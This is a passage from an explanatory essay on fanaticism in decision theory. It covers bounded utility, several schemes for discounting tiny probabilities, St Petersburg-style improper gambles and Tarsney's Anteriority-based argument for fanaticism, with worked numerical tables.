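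Choosing other weights for the bad outcomes does not help. Take any two outcomes, one better than the other. If the better one has the smaller weight, replacing the worse one with it lowers the worth of a prospect whose other outcome is bad enough, as it did above. If the better one has the larger weight, the same replacement lowers the worth of a prospect whose other outcome is good enough, because it reduces that outcome's share of the total weight. When utility has no limit in either direction, outcomes that are bad enough and good enough always exist. So stochastic dominance requires every outcome to have the same weight, and with equal weights the theory is expected utility theory with unbounded utility, which is fanatical.

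A totalist who sets utility equal to value and leaves both happiness and suffering unlimited therefore cannot rely on the weights to refuse the long shot, because the theory then reduces to expected value theory. Utility needs a limit on at least one side, and if it has one, the same ranking can also be described with utility limited on both sides. Weights can still be useful, since they permit Allais's choices and satisfy Betweenness, and stakes-sensitivity gives an independent reason to reject Wilkinson's scale independence. But refusing Dyson's Wager depends on a bound on utility, which Arrow and other economists also inferred from the St Petersburg gamble.

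## Other theories that refuse the gamble, and what they cost

Weighted-linear utility theory recommends refusing Dyson's Wager only if utility has an upper limit, which most decision theorists accept anyway. Other opponents of fanaticism leave utility unlimited but ignore very small probabilities. A third group argues that people rarely have evidence for such probabilities.

### A ceiling on utility

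An agent with capped utility still maximises expected utility, but no outcome has a utility above some maximum M or below −M. Any given sure improvement is therefore worth more than a small enough chance of any prize.

The main attraction of a ceiling on utility is that it leaves the rest of the standard theory in place. Economists usually derive expected utility theory from a few axioms about preferences, and Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that these axioms imply a ceiling. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, the continuity axiom requires the agent to prefer Y to a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is small enough. Without a ceiling, X can itself be a gamble with infinite expected utility, and then no chance of X is small enough. A fanatic can avoid this problem by applying the axioms only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but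 an agent whose utility has a ceiling needs no such restriction. The agent also doesn't have to accept a ceiling on value, since the ceiling on utility can represent an attitude to risk.

The cost is that the agent is nearly indifferent to further gains near the ceiling, and to further losses near the floor. Kosonen has a case in which a fair coin decides the outcome:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
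| C | a trillion unhappy lives | one lollipop |
| D | a quadrillion unhappy lives | two lollipops |

For illustration, suppose the capped function x/(x + 1,000) from earlier extends symmetrically to losses, an unhappy life counts as −1, and a lollipop counts as one hundred-thousandth of a happy life. The extra 999 trillion unhappy lives lower the utility of heads by about 10⁻⁹, while the second lollipop raises the utility of tails by about 10⁻⁸, so the agent chooses D.

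A defender can reply that the ceiling is too low. If we replace 1,000 with 10³⁰ in the function, a quadrillion lives is far below the limit and the agent chooses C. But as with the weighted-linear agent, raising the number also makes the agent accept longer odds. It will now give up the certainty of saving one life for a chance only slightly better than one in 10³⁰, if the payoff is large enough.

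Kosonen raises a different problem, that people who combine a ceiling with totalism sometimes choose an option that is better for no one and worse for some. Suppose a planner can either give a million people a benefit of 1 each for certain, or flip a single coin and give them 3 each if it lands heads and nothing otherwise. Each person evaluates their own prospects with x/(x + 1,000), and the planner applies the same function to the total.

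| Evaluated by | Sure benefit of 1 each | Half chance of 3 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| each person | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |
| the planner | 0.999 | 0.500 |

Everyone would prefer the coin toss, but the planner chooses the sure benefit, because the total of a million is already close to the ceiling. This is awkward for a theory on which only people's welfare matters. But it isn't a reason to become a fanatic, because a fanatic with logarithmic utility makes the same kind of choice if the coin toss offers a half chance of a benefit of 4.

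### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own response to the St Petersburg gamble was that people should neglect cases with a very small probability. Later writers proposed specific thresholds:

| Proposer | Threshold | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man has about this chance of dying within a day, and reasonable people ignore it. |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The daily risk of death differs by this much between men of 37 and 47, and nobody loses sleep over it. |
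| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton would pay about $50 to play the St Petersburg gamble. |

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". Monton also thinks people should not base life-changing decisions on probabilities so small that a tiny adjustment to them would reverse the decision. Each person may choose their own threshold, within reason.

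Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, defends a weaker view, on which people may ignore sufficiently small probabilities but don't have to. Smith argues that every rule for a practical activity must allow some tolerance, and that decision theory is such a rule. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares this to a building plan that calls for a board 10.5 cm wide, give or take 2 mm. But a builder can explain why 2 mm makes no difference, perhaps because the screws hold equally well. Smith needs a similar explanation of why ignoring a small chance of an enormous prize makes no difference, which fanatics deny.

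Under the simplest rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the agent drops every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and then maximises expected utility. Barrett describes a donor who can either save 1,000 people for certain or fund research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives. With a threshold of one in a billion, the donor ignores the chance of success and saves the 1,000 people.

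The trouble with this rule is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a hundred million, and a lottery has a billion tickets, one of which will be drawn at random. Drawing ticket 1 saves 1,000,001 people, drawing ticket 2 saves 1,000,002, and so on. Each outcome has a probability of one in a billion, so the agent ignores them all and has nothing left to average, even though the lottery is certain to save more than a million people.

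Counting results with the same utility as a single outcome would help if every ticket saved exactly a million people, but here no two tickets save the same number. Another option is to lower the threshold until some results are no longer ignored. Kosonen replies that this fails for a dart thrown at a board where every point has a different prize, since each point may have a probability of zero. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a drive to the shop, which might carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of an accident. The risk in any particular inch of the journey is far smaller, so a driver who divided the trip into inches would see no reason to wear a seat belt.

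### Cutting off the tails

Tail discounting avoids this problem by ignoring extreme results instead of improbable ones. The agent orders a prospect's possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts off probability equal to the threshold at each end, and takes the expected utility of what remains. If two prospects tie, the one with the higher expected utility before the cuts is better. In the lottery above, the agent cuts off the ten best and the ten worst tickets and averages the utilities of the other 999,999,980. In Barrett's example, the donor cuts off the entire 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success.

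The repair also deals with a violation of dominance. Kosonen compares two prospects, using an unrealistically high threshold of 3% to keep the arithmetic simple:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays at least as much as A in every state, and more in state 2. A naive discounter nevertheless prefers A. Dropping the 1% chance of $100 from A leaves an expected value of 0.50/0.99 × $10, or about $5.05. Dropping the 2% chance of $100 from B leaves 0.49/0.98 × $10, or exactly $5. Raising the prize in state 2 from $10 to $100 makes the prospect worse by the discounter's ranking, because the discounter ignores the $100 as too improbable but would have counted the $10.

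With tail discounting, the agent cuts 3% from each end of both prospects. Each then has a 46% chance of nothing and a 48% chance of $10, so both are worth about $5.11, and the tie-breaker favours B, as it should. Barrett states a simpler version, in which the agent drops every value in a tail and keeps the others whole. That version gives $5.05 and $5 again here, so it violates dominance, although Barrett says that tail discounting does not.

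Tail discounters with unlimited utility are as fanatical as anyone about probabilities above their threshold. With Monton's threshold, an agent would let a billion people die for a one in a quadrillion chance of saving enough others. Kosonen finds this no less objectionable than accepting slightly longer odds, and concludes that no threshold rules out all and only the objectionable choices. Barrett makes the threshold vague, which removes the sudden change but still leaves some extremely long odds acceptable.

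### Ignoring small chances of making a difference

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either leads to fanatical choices of its own or produces circular preferences.

Barrett gives an example in which tail discounting leads to a fanatical choice. Suppose there is already a 1% chance, whatever the donor does, that the future will contain 10²⁷ happy lives, and funding the research raises this to 1% plus 10⁻¹⁸. The outcome is no longer in the tail, because its probability is far above the threshold. The donor ignores a little of the 1% and counts the rest, including the tiny increase, and so funds the research instead of saving 1,000 people. The long shot has become attractive because of a 1% chance that the donor did nothing to create.

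Barrett's preferred theory, difference-making discounting, is meant to prevent this. The agent works out how much better or worse each option would make things than they would otherwise be, then applies tail discounting to those differences. The research has only a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of making an enormous difference, so the donor ignores that chance and saves the 1,000 people.

The circle appears because each trade changes what would happen if the person declined the next one. Suppose the threshold for ignoring a risk is 5%, and a person is certain to get $1 million. They will accept a 5% risk of losing the million in return for a sure $50, and then a further 5% risk for another $50. They now have a 10% risk of missing out on the million. Swapping back would cost them $100 but remove the whole 10%, which is too large to ignore, so they swap back. If each swap carries a small fee, they have paid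 three fees to end up where they started. According to Cibinel, letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't solve the problem either.

### Small risks that add up

In 2016 the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected that ignoring small probabilities can lead people to accept high risks for little reward. Suppose someone with Buffon's threshold can press a button that pays $1 and carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. The risk of each press is below the threshold, so they ignore it and keep pressing. Pressing the button 100,000 times would earn them $100,000, but they would have less than a 1% chance of surviving.

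Smith and Monton reply that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The chance of dying over the whole series is far above the threshold, so the person shouldn't start. This is sensible for one person with one button, but it is harder to accept when different people make the choices.

Suppose an asteroid is about to destroy life on Earth, and a billion people each control a missile with an independent one in a billion chance of deflecting it. If they all fire, the chance of success is about 63%. If each of them ignores a chance of one in a billion, nobody fires. Evaluating their choices together gives the right result, but Kosonen points out that whether each person should fire then depends on how many others have missiles, even if those others are far away and beyond anyone's influence. On this view, someone with the only missile should not bother to fire it.

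The reply at least doesn't bring back the problem of Pascal's mugger. If a vast number of people each met the mugger, their chances of a reward would not be independent, because they would all depend on whether he has magical powers. The chance that at least one of them gets the reward therefore stays tiny however many hand over their wallets.

The principle that counted against the planner with capped utility is also a problem for people who ignore small probabilities. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air over a celebrating crowd. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's risk of being hit is small enough to ignore. Firing is therefore better for every individual, even though the bullet will probably hit somebody.

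### How to lose money for certain

According to Kosonen, one of the hardest problems for every version may be that a series of trades can leave the agent worse off whatever happens. The problem arises because combining gambles can push a probability below the threshold. Barrett gives an example with a threshold of 5%, but one can adapt it to a threshold of one in a billion. A fair coin determines what is in two boxes:

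| Box | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | 1.5 in a billion chance of $1 quadrillion, otherwise nothing | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $10 |

The agent uses tail discounting and values every dollar equally.

1. Before the toss, the overall chance of winning the quadrillion is 0.75 in a billion, so the agent ignores it. Risky is then worth about $10 and Safe about $505. If the agent can have Risky for nothing or Safe for $5, it pays for Safe.
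2. If the coin lands heads, the chance of the quadrillion rises to 1.5 in a billion. The agent cuts off one in a billion and counts the remaining 0.5 in a billion, which is worth $500,000. It pays $5 to swap Safe for Risky.
3. If the coin lands tails, Risky contains $20 and Safe contains $10. The agent again pays $5 to swap.

Either way the agent ends up with Risky and has paid $10, when it could have had Risky for nothing at the start.

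Looking ahead does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent can either pay $5 for Safe now or wait for the toss and then take either box for free. It foresees that it would choose Risky after the toss, which it now considers much worse than Safe. So it pays $5 for a box it could have had for free by waiting.

The agent could avoid both losses by committing to Safe in advance and sticking to it. But after heads it would be keeping $1,000 when, by its own standards, Risky is worth 500 times as much. Barrett's main reply is that fanatics can also be exploited, and for unlimited amounts, using versions of the St Petersburg gamble. That is true, but those versions need infinitely many possible prizes, whereas this case needs only two boxes and a coin.

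### What people know, and what their evidence supports

In the theories so far, the agent assigns a probability to the long shot and then decides how much weight to give it. One could instead question whether the agent should use that probability in the decision at all.

On a view that Kosonen calls knowledge-based discounting and credits to the philosopher Hong, people should ignore every possibility that they know will not happen and maximise expected utility over the rest. Pascal knows that the mugger won't deliver a thousand quadrillion happy days, so he keeps his wallet. A defender doesn't have to choose a threshold probability, because the discounting depends on what people know. However, the view avoids fanaticism in every case only if people can know that a lottery ticket will lose merely because it is very unlikely to win, and many philosophers deny that they can.

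Kosonen shows that this view can also cost people money. Ticket A pays a fortune for guessing all seven numbers in a lottery, and ticket B pays a modest sum for guessing at least five. Suppose a person knows that A will lose but doesn't know that B will. They hold B, and if they guess at least five numbers correctly, someone will offer them A in exchange. With at most two more correct numbers needed, they would no longer know that A will lose, so they would swap. At present they regard A as worthless, so they will pay to prevent the offer, even though they could refuse it when it comes. Kosonen suggests that one way to avoid this is to hold that people who know something always know that they know it. The person then couldn't know that A will lose while being unsure whether they are about to lose that knowledge.

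Rethink Priorities makes a more modest argument, which starts from the difference between known chances and uncertainty about how the world works. We know the chance of each number in a fair roulette game, but nobody has a comparable model of how often muggers turn out to be magicians. Evidence also has limited resolution. A ruler marked only in centimetres may show that a board is about 10.5 cm wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, a person's evidence about a speculative technology may not distinguish a probability of zero from one in 900 million.

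This matters because remote possibilities often favour opposite choices. Suppose a mugger promises $1 billion in return for a wallet containing $1, and the victim thinks the promise has a one in a billion chance of being kept. The victim can also imagine a second mugger who would offer $2 billion to anyone who had refused the first. The better choice depends on whether the probability of the second offer is above one in 2 billion, and nobody has evidence that could settle this. Rethink Priorities concludes that in such cases people may treat these probabilities as zero.

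The case for rounding down does not extend to every small probability. If one missile might stop an asteroid and its chance of success is somewhere between zero and one in 900 million, Rethink Priorities thinks people should lean towards the higher figure, because wasting a missile is much less bad than losing the Earth. Rounding down is more reasonable when there are many remote possibilities on both sides.

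An expected value maximiser could use an average instead of rounding down to zero. If every value between zero and one in 900 million is equally likely to be right, the average is one in 1.8 billion. One of Rethink Priorities' answers is that using the average can lead to fanaticism, but that is no objection when the question is whether fanaticism is true. The better answer is that it may be reasonable to dislike acting on unknown probabilities. Even then, permission to round down could be very broad, because Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people who give any credence to deterministic models will often have zero within their range, and might then always be allowed to round down.

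These views are about what people should believe, whereas fanaticism is about what they should prefer when the probabilities are given. A fanatic could accept everything Rethink Priorities says, refuse to fund positronium research because nobody has evidence that it has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, and still hold that such a chance would be worth taking if it were real. We can test the fanatic's claim by replacing the research with 332 tosses of a fair coin, which have a known chance of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ of all landing heads. Rethink Priorities leaves open what people should do when the chances are known. Hong's view applies to the coins only if someone can know before the first toss that they won't all land heads.

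Kosonen objects to assigning troublesome gambles a probability of zero in order to avoid paradoxes, because probabilities should depend on evidence rather than convenience.

### Barrett's defence, tested on two arguments

Barrett defends moderation, the rejection of fanaticism, without defending any single moderate theory. He claims that some arguments for fanaticism affect only certain moderate theories, while the rest raise equally serious problems for fanatics. He also treats moderation as the default, so he favours it if the two sides have equally serious problems. Wilkinson distrusts the intuition behind that default, so he would call the same result a draw.

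Beckstead and Thomas's raffle is an argument of the first kind. In it, the capped agent rejected the seventh of a thousand changes to a rescue, although each change saved ten times as many people in 99% of the winning cases and lost only one life in the rest. Barrett is right about this example. A tail discounter with a threshold of one in a billion accepts all thousand changes, because a 10% chance of winning is far above the threshold and every extra life counts fully.

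The argument applies again, however, if the chance of winning is close to the threshold. Suppose the ticket has a 1.005 in a billion chance of winning, and the rescue would save 1,000 people. The first change would raise the number saved to 10,000 in 99% of winning cases and lower it to 999 in the rest.

| | Original rescue | Changed rescue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut off (1 in a billion) | saving 1,000 | saving 10,000, and a little of the chance of saving 999 |
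| Left over (0.005 in a billion) | saving 1,000 | saving 999 |

The agent therefore rejects the change, and would still reject it if the 10,000 were replaced by any larger number. Tail discounters make the same strange choice as the capped agent, but only at odds of about one in a billion. A moderate could fairly reply that nobody's intuitions about such odds are reliable, but Wilkinson gives the same reply to people who find fanaticism absurd.

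The argument from remote events is meant to be of the second kind. Moderates must let lives they can't affect influence their choices, but Russell showed that fanatics who accept stochastic dominance sometimes must too. Wilkinson responded by requiring only that independent events make no difference. Barrett replies that this requirement has little practical use, because few remote events are independent of our choices. Facts about physics or human nature that we are unsure of could affect both how well the ancient Egyptians lived and how our projects turn out.

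The problem still affects tail discounters more widely than expected value maximisers. Expected value maximisers run into it only with gambles that have infinitely many possible outcomes, whereas tail discounters run into it with finite gambles, as Barrett's donor did. Kosonen adds that this happens even when the remote events are independent.

Difference-making discounting ignores what the agent cannot affect, but as a result it violates stochastic dominance. Suppose we extend Barrett's earlier table, in which the number of unaffected lives was 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, to two billion equally likely cases. The agent can add one life for certain, or take a gamble that adds ten billion lives in the first case and none in the others. With the sure life, the total is equally likely to be any number from 1 to two billion. The gamble gives the same totals, except with ten billion in place of two billion.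 The agent ignores a chance of one in two billion and chooses the sure life, even though the gamble is at least as likely to reach any given total.

Barrett accepts this result, and someone who cares about the difference they personally make may accept it too. A totalist will find it much harder to accept. If all that matters is how much value the world contains, there seems to be little reason to choose an option that gives a worse chance of reaching a high total and no better chance of reaching any other.

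## Gambles with infinitely many outcomes: the case that fanaticism undermines itself

Fanaticism, like its rejection, has unwelcome consequences. If gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, a fanatic must rank some gambles above every one of their possible prizes. For someone who maximises expected value, the St Petersburg gamble is one example, since its expected value is infinite and each of its prizes is finite. The same problem arises for any fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance and transitivity, even one who doesn't maximise expected value.

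### A gamble better than all its prizes

We can build one by keeping the coin flips of the St Petersburg gamble, where the chance of stopping at flip n is 1 in 2ⁿ, and choosing new prizes one at a time. The first prize can be anything good. Fanaticism implies that some second prize is large enough that a 1/4 chance of it, and otherwise nothing, is better than the first prize for certain. Similarly, some third prize is large enough that a 1/8 chance of it, and otherwise nothing, is better than the second prize for certain, and so on without end.

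The whole gamble has a 1/4 chance of paying the second prize and pays something in every other case. It therefore stochastically dominates a simpler gamble with a 1/4 chance of the second prize and nothing otherwise. That simpler gamble is better than the first prize for certain, so by transitivity the whole gamble is too. The same reasoning with the third prize shows that the whole gamble is better than the second prize for certain, and so on up the list.

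How fast the prizes have to grow depends on the fanatic's attitude to risk. Starting from a first prize of 1, these are the smallest prizes that will do for three of the fanatics described earlier:

| Prize | Probability | Expected value maximiser | Square-root utility | Logarithmic utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1/4 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Third | 1/8 | 32 | 1,024 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
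| Fourth | 1/16 | 512 | 262,144 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ |

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, call a gamble improper if it is better than all its possible outcomes, or worse than all of them. Suppose a fanatic plays an improper gamble of the first sort and wins the fortieth prize, which is immense and was very unlikely. The fanatic still ranks a fresh play above that prize, so if the organiser offers to exchange the prize for another play, the fanatic accepts. The same would be true of any other prize. The fanatic therefore knows before the first flip that they will want to give up whatever they win to play again, and that they will want to do the same after the next play.

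An agent with the capped utility function x/(x + 1,000) doesn't have this problem. If the St Petersburg prizes are lives saved, this agent values the gamble the same as saving about 9.6 people for certain, so it would exchange a prize of 8 lives for another play but keep a prize of 16.

Limiting the number of flips also removes the problem, but a high limit leaves only a small chance of winning a prize worth keeping. If the game stops after 100 flips, it is worth 100 to an expected value maximiser, who returns any prize up to 64 and keeps anything from 128 up. The chance of winning a prize worth keeping is then about 1 in 64. With a limit of a million flips, it is about 1 in 524,000, and without a limit it is zero.

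### Paying for a trade that never happens

Russell and Isaacs show that wanting another go can cost money. In their example, Lin values every dollar equally and holds ticket A for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 plus ticket B, which is for the same gamble with a different coin, in exchange for A. The ride there costs $50. Since A and B are equally good, B with an extra $50 is better than A, so Lin sets off.

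On the stranger's porch, Lin sees on her phone that the B coin first landed heads on the fourth flip. Ticket B is worth $16, so the trade would now bring her $116. Ticket A, whose coin nobody has flipped yet, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B's result. If the stranger had added $2 million instead of $100, Lin would have been willing to pay $1 million for the ride, and could have lost that much.

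Lin could avoid this loss by looking ahead, because she would foresee that she won't trade, and so would stay at home. But in Russell and Isaacs's second version, looking ahead costs her money. The stranger is coming to her, and will tell her how A turned out before offering B in return for A and $100. Lin foresees that she will accept, however A turns out. At present she would rather have A and lose $50 than have B and lose $100, so she pays $50 to call off the meeting. Yet she could have let the meeting go ahead, refused the trade and kept A without paying anything.

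In both versions Lin would be better off not learning something. She would also have to ignore good advice. If a friend with the same values had seen B's result and could tell her only which ticket to choose, the friend would say A. Lin would still think B with the extra money was better.

She could make a plan and stick to it, but Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to giving up on decision theory for every choice after the first. Another reply is that rational agents need not avoid dominated options in infinite cases, as the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004. That is plausible when there are infinitely many options and each is worse than some other, since the agent then has to choose a dominated one. But Lin could have stayed at home, which no other option dominated. The three also argue that people can't be blamed for failing to control their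 future selves. If that excuses Lin, it equally excuses people who lose money through a finite series of trades.

### The principle that fails, and its link to bounded utility

Lin always respects dominance, but she violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, a version of the infinite sure-thing principle that Wilkinson rejected. This version applies to a list of events, exactly one of which will occur. If B is at least as good as A given each event, and better given some event that could occur, then B is better overall. Lin satisfies the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is the same rule for finite lists.

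The infinite version would require Lin to have contradictory preferences. Whatever result A gives, she prefers the unplayed B, so she would have to prefer B overall. But whatever result B gives, she prefers the unplayed A, so she would also have to prefer A overall. The Negative Reflection principle that Russell used against Wilkinson's Indology argument is closely related to the infinite version.

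Russell and Isaacs also state the rule for probabilities alone, under the name Countable Independence. If a gamble first selects one of a list of prospects at random, replacing those prospects with better ones must improve the gamble. Improper gambles violate this rule. If a gamble G is better than each of its prizes, then replacing every prize with a ticket for G should produce a gamble better than G. But the new gamble always leads to a play of G, so it gives the same chance of each prize as G does.

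Y counts as at least twice as good as X, relative to some baseline, if an even chance of Y or the baseline is at least as good as X for certain. Russell and Isaacs prove that complete and transitive preferences satisfy Countable Independence exactly when they satisfy its finite version and contain no endless sequence of prospects each at least twice as good as the last. If ordinary numbers can represent the agent's utilities, this is equivalent to utility having a ceiling and a floor.

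The result still allows infinite differences in value. Maggie, another of their characters, prefers any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. She considers the park only when the chances of the aquarium are equal. No single scale of numbers can represent her preferences, but they satisfy Countable Independence. So the principle permits an attitude that looks fanatical about one pair of goods, but rules out an endless series of goods, each infinitely better than the one before.

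As Russell and Isaacs say, the argument should persuade only people who accept the finite sure-thing principle. Bottomley and Williamson can't make much use of it, because an agent with Allais's preferences already predictably reverses its choice in a case with three sums of money.

### An argument that starts from individuals

Fanatics could accept these consequences if they had a good enough argument for their view. The argument that Tarsney considers the strongest, although it doesn't convince him, evaluates a gamble by what it offers each possible person. Besides transitivity, it has three premises:

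- Anteriority: if every possible person has the same chance of existing under two prospects, and the same chances of each level of welfare, then the prospects are equally good.
- Superdominance: if every possible outcome of one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, then the first prospect is better.
- Positive Additions: for any two outcomes, adding enough people with good enough lives to one of them makes it better than the other.

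Suppose the safe option adds 900 happy lives for certain. Take four groups of 1,000 possible people and four equally likely states of the world. Under the prospect Spread, a different group exists in each state. Under the prospect Concentrated, all four groups exist in state 1 and none exist in the other three.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added under Spread | group 1 | group 2 | group 3 | group 4 |
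| Added under Concentrated | groups 1, 2, 3 and 4 | nobody | nobody | nobody |

Spread adds 1,000 happy lives whatever happens, so it is better than the safe option by Superdominance. Each of the 4,000 possible people has a 1/4 chance of the same happy life under both Spread and Concentrated, so the two are equally good by Anteriority. By transitivity, Concentrated is better than the safe option, even though it has a 3/4 chance of adding nobody. With 10¹⁰⁰ groups and 10¹⁰⁰ states, the same steps show that a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰³ happy lives is better than 900 for certain. Positive Additions guarantees that, for any safe option, some group size is large enough for the first step.

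The argument doesn't depend on expected value theory or totalism. It works even if each extra life adds less value than the one before, as long as enough good lives can make up for any loss. It fails if populations of different sizes can't be compared in value, or if no number of happy lives can outweigh some kinds of suffering.

Anteriority is appealing because, if two prospects offer exactly the same to every possible person, it is hard to see for whom one could be better. But the principle rules out any concern with how people's fortunes are correlated. In Tarsney's example, a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build one of two spacecraft. Design 1 works only if one theory of physics is true, and Design 2 works only if an equally likely rival theory is true. If the first theory is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations,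 and if the second is true, it probably contains none.

Everyone's prospects are the same whichever spacecraft humanity builds. But Design 2 makes it almost certain that intelligent life will continue somewhere, while Design 1 leaves nearly an even chance that it won't. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer Design 2, even at some extra cost, which Anteriority rules out. Someone who cares only about what happens to individuals may reply that Design 2 is no better than Design 1 for anyone. But the example involves no tiny probabilities, so anyone who prefers Design 2 has a reason to reject Anteriority that doesn't depend on disliking long shots.

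### The premises contradict one another

If gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, these premises contradict each other when combined with a mirror image of Positive Additions, which says that adding enough people with bad enough lives can make any outcome worse than any other.

The following table shows a simple version for a totalist. A happy life counts as 1 and a miserable one as −1. Each group has twice as many members as the one before, and each entry is a group's total welfare.

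| | State 1 (1/2) | State 2 (1/4) | State 3 (1/8) | State 4 (1/16) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 (1 person) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Group 2 (2 people) | not born | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Group 3 (4 people) | not born | not born | 4 | −4 |
| Group 4 (8 people) | not born | not born | not born | 8 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table continues forever, and the total is 1 in every state. This is the same pattern as doubling the stake after each loss until a win leaves the gambler one unit ahead.

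Swapping happy and miserable lives throughout the table makes the total −1 in every state, but nobody's prospects change. The person in group 1 had a 1/2 chance of a happy life, in state 1, and a 1/2 chance of a miserable one, in the later states. After the swap the miserable life is in state 1 and the happy one in the later states, so the chances are the same. The members of group 2 still have a 1/4 chance of each kind of life. So by Anteriority the two prospects are equally good, but by Superdominance the original is better.

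Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, had already found a related contradiction that doesn't need both good and bad lives. A coin is tossed until it first lands tails, on toss n, and God then presses a red or a blue button at random. Someone on Saturn has set the blue button to create 2ⁿ happy Saturnians. You must choose which button will create 2ⁿ happy Jovians. If you choose red, 2ⁿ people will exist whichever button God presses. If you choose blue, there is an even chance of 2ⁿ⁺¹ people or nobody.

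Each possible person is as likely to exist under red as under blue. Yet the chances of each total number of people are the same as in Wilkinson's example of two gambles that depend on one coin toss. Red has an even chance of 2 people where blue has an even chance of nobody. Red therefore stochastically dominates blue, so Anteriority conflicts with dominance. Goodsell concludes that we must reject Anteriority.

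The difficulty extends beyond utilitarianism and expected value maximisation. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, find a conflict between two similar principles: that what is better for everyone is better overall, and that what is sure to turn out better is better. The conflict arises for many other ways of combining people's interests and many other decision theories.

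### Restricting the principles or the gambles

Since the argument for fanaticism needs only finitely many states, its defenders can restrict Anteriority to simpler gambles. Goodsell considers a version for gambles with finitely many possible people and finds it consistent with the other principles in the paradox. But a problem remains if totalism is true and there is no limit to how good a life can be. Suppose Ann and Bob are certain to be the only people who exist. In prospect I, they both get the same St Petersburg prize. In prospect II, one of them, chosen at random, gets 2 and the other gets twice a St Petersburg prize.

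| Probability | Total welfare in I | Total welfare in II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 10 |
| 1/8 | 16 | 18 |

Ann and Bob each have a half chance of 2, a quarter chance of 4 and so on in both prospects, but the total is always more likely to be high in prospect II. So either the restriction must limit the number of outcomes as well as the number of people, or there must be a limit to how good a life can be.

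Many rules that hold for finite collections fail for infinite ones, so a restriction of this kind isn't absurd, but justifying it is harder. The reason for accepting Anteriority was that nobody's prospects differ, which is as true of Ann and Bob as of the four groups in the argument for fanaticism. A defender of the restriction has to explain why that reason is good enough for the four groups but not for Ann and Bob.

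A bolder response is to deny that gambles with unlimited prizes are possible. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1965 that anyone who offers the St Petersburg gamble is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, replies that the organiser doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose the prize for stopping at flip n is 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, and the chance that the organiser will pay it is 1 in 2ⁿ. The prize then adds 4ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value, just as before. Jeffrey would have to show that the chance of payment falls faster than this.

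Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, points out that uncertainty about a constant risk of extinction can have the same effect without an organiser. Suppose humanity faces the same risk every year, and we think any figure between 0 and 1% is equally likely. If the risk is 1%, humanity can expect to last 100 years, and if it is 0.001%, 100,000 years. Averaged over all the possible figures, the expected length of humanity's future is infinite, although humanity is certain to die out eventually. One can doubt that the risk stays constant or that it could be arbitrarily low, but those are questions about the world, and it would be odd to settle them by appeal to a puzzle in decision theory.

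### Accepting a ceiling

An agent with bounded utility can face all these gambles without wanting to return every prize. It still has to reject Anteriority, because Anteriority conflicts with Superdominance in the doubling table whatever the agent's attitude to risk. But it has no reason to accept Anteriority, since it may well prefer Spread to Concentrated.

Goodsell thinks such a ceiling has unacceptable implications. Suppose n happy lives are almost enough to reach the ceiling, and a fair coin toss determines whether the world contains one happy person or 100n newborn babies. One option gives the single person an extra chocolate bar on heads and saves n of the babies on tails. The other gives no chocolate but saves all the babies on tails. If n is large enough, the agent chooses the option with the chocolate. Goodsell considers this judgement ridiculous, as do several others who have discussed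 such cases.

Russell and Isaacs are drawn to this too. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who observed that someone with bounded utility must at some point be willing to trade a thousand years of happiness in the distant future for a Snickers bar today, a preference they find weird. They also imagine a Methuselah who values any chance of a long enough life at more than a dollar, and his preferences seem fine to them. But he can be led into Lin's kind of trouble, with years of life in place of dollars. Russell and Isaacs end by saying they are not sure what to think.

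### Larger number systems

Standard arithmetic has only one positive infinity, so the St Petersburg gamble and a half chance of playing it have the same expected value. Several philosophers have tried to give them different values by using number systems that contain many infinite numbers.

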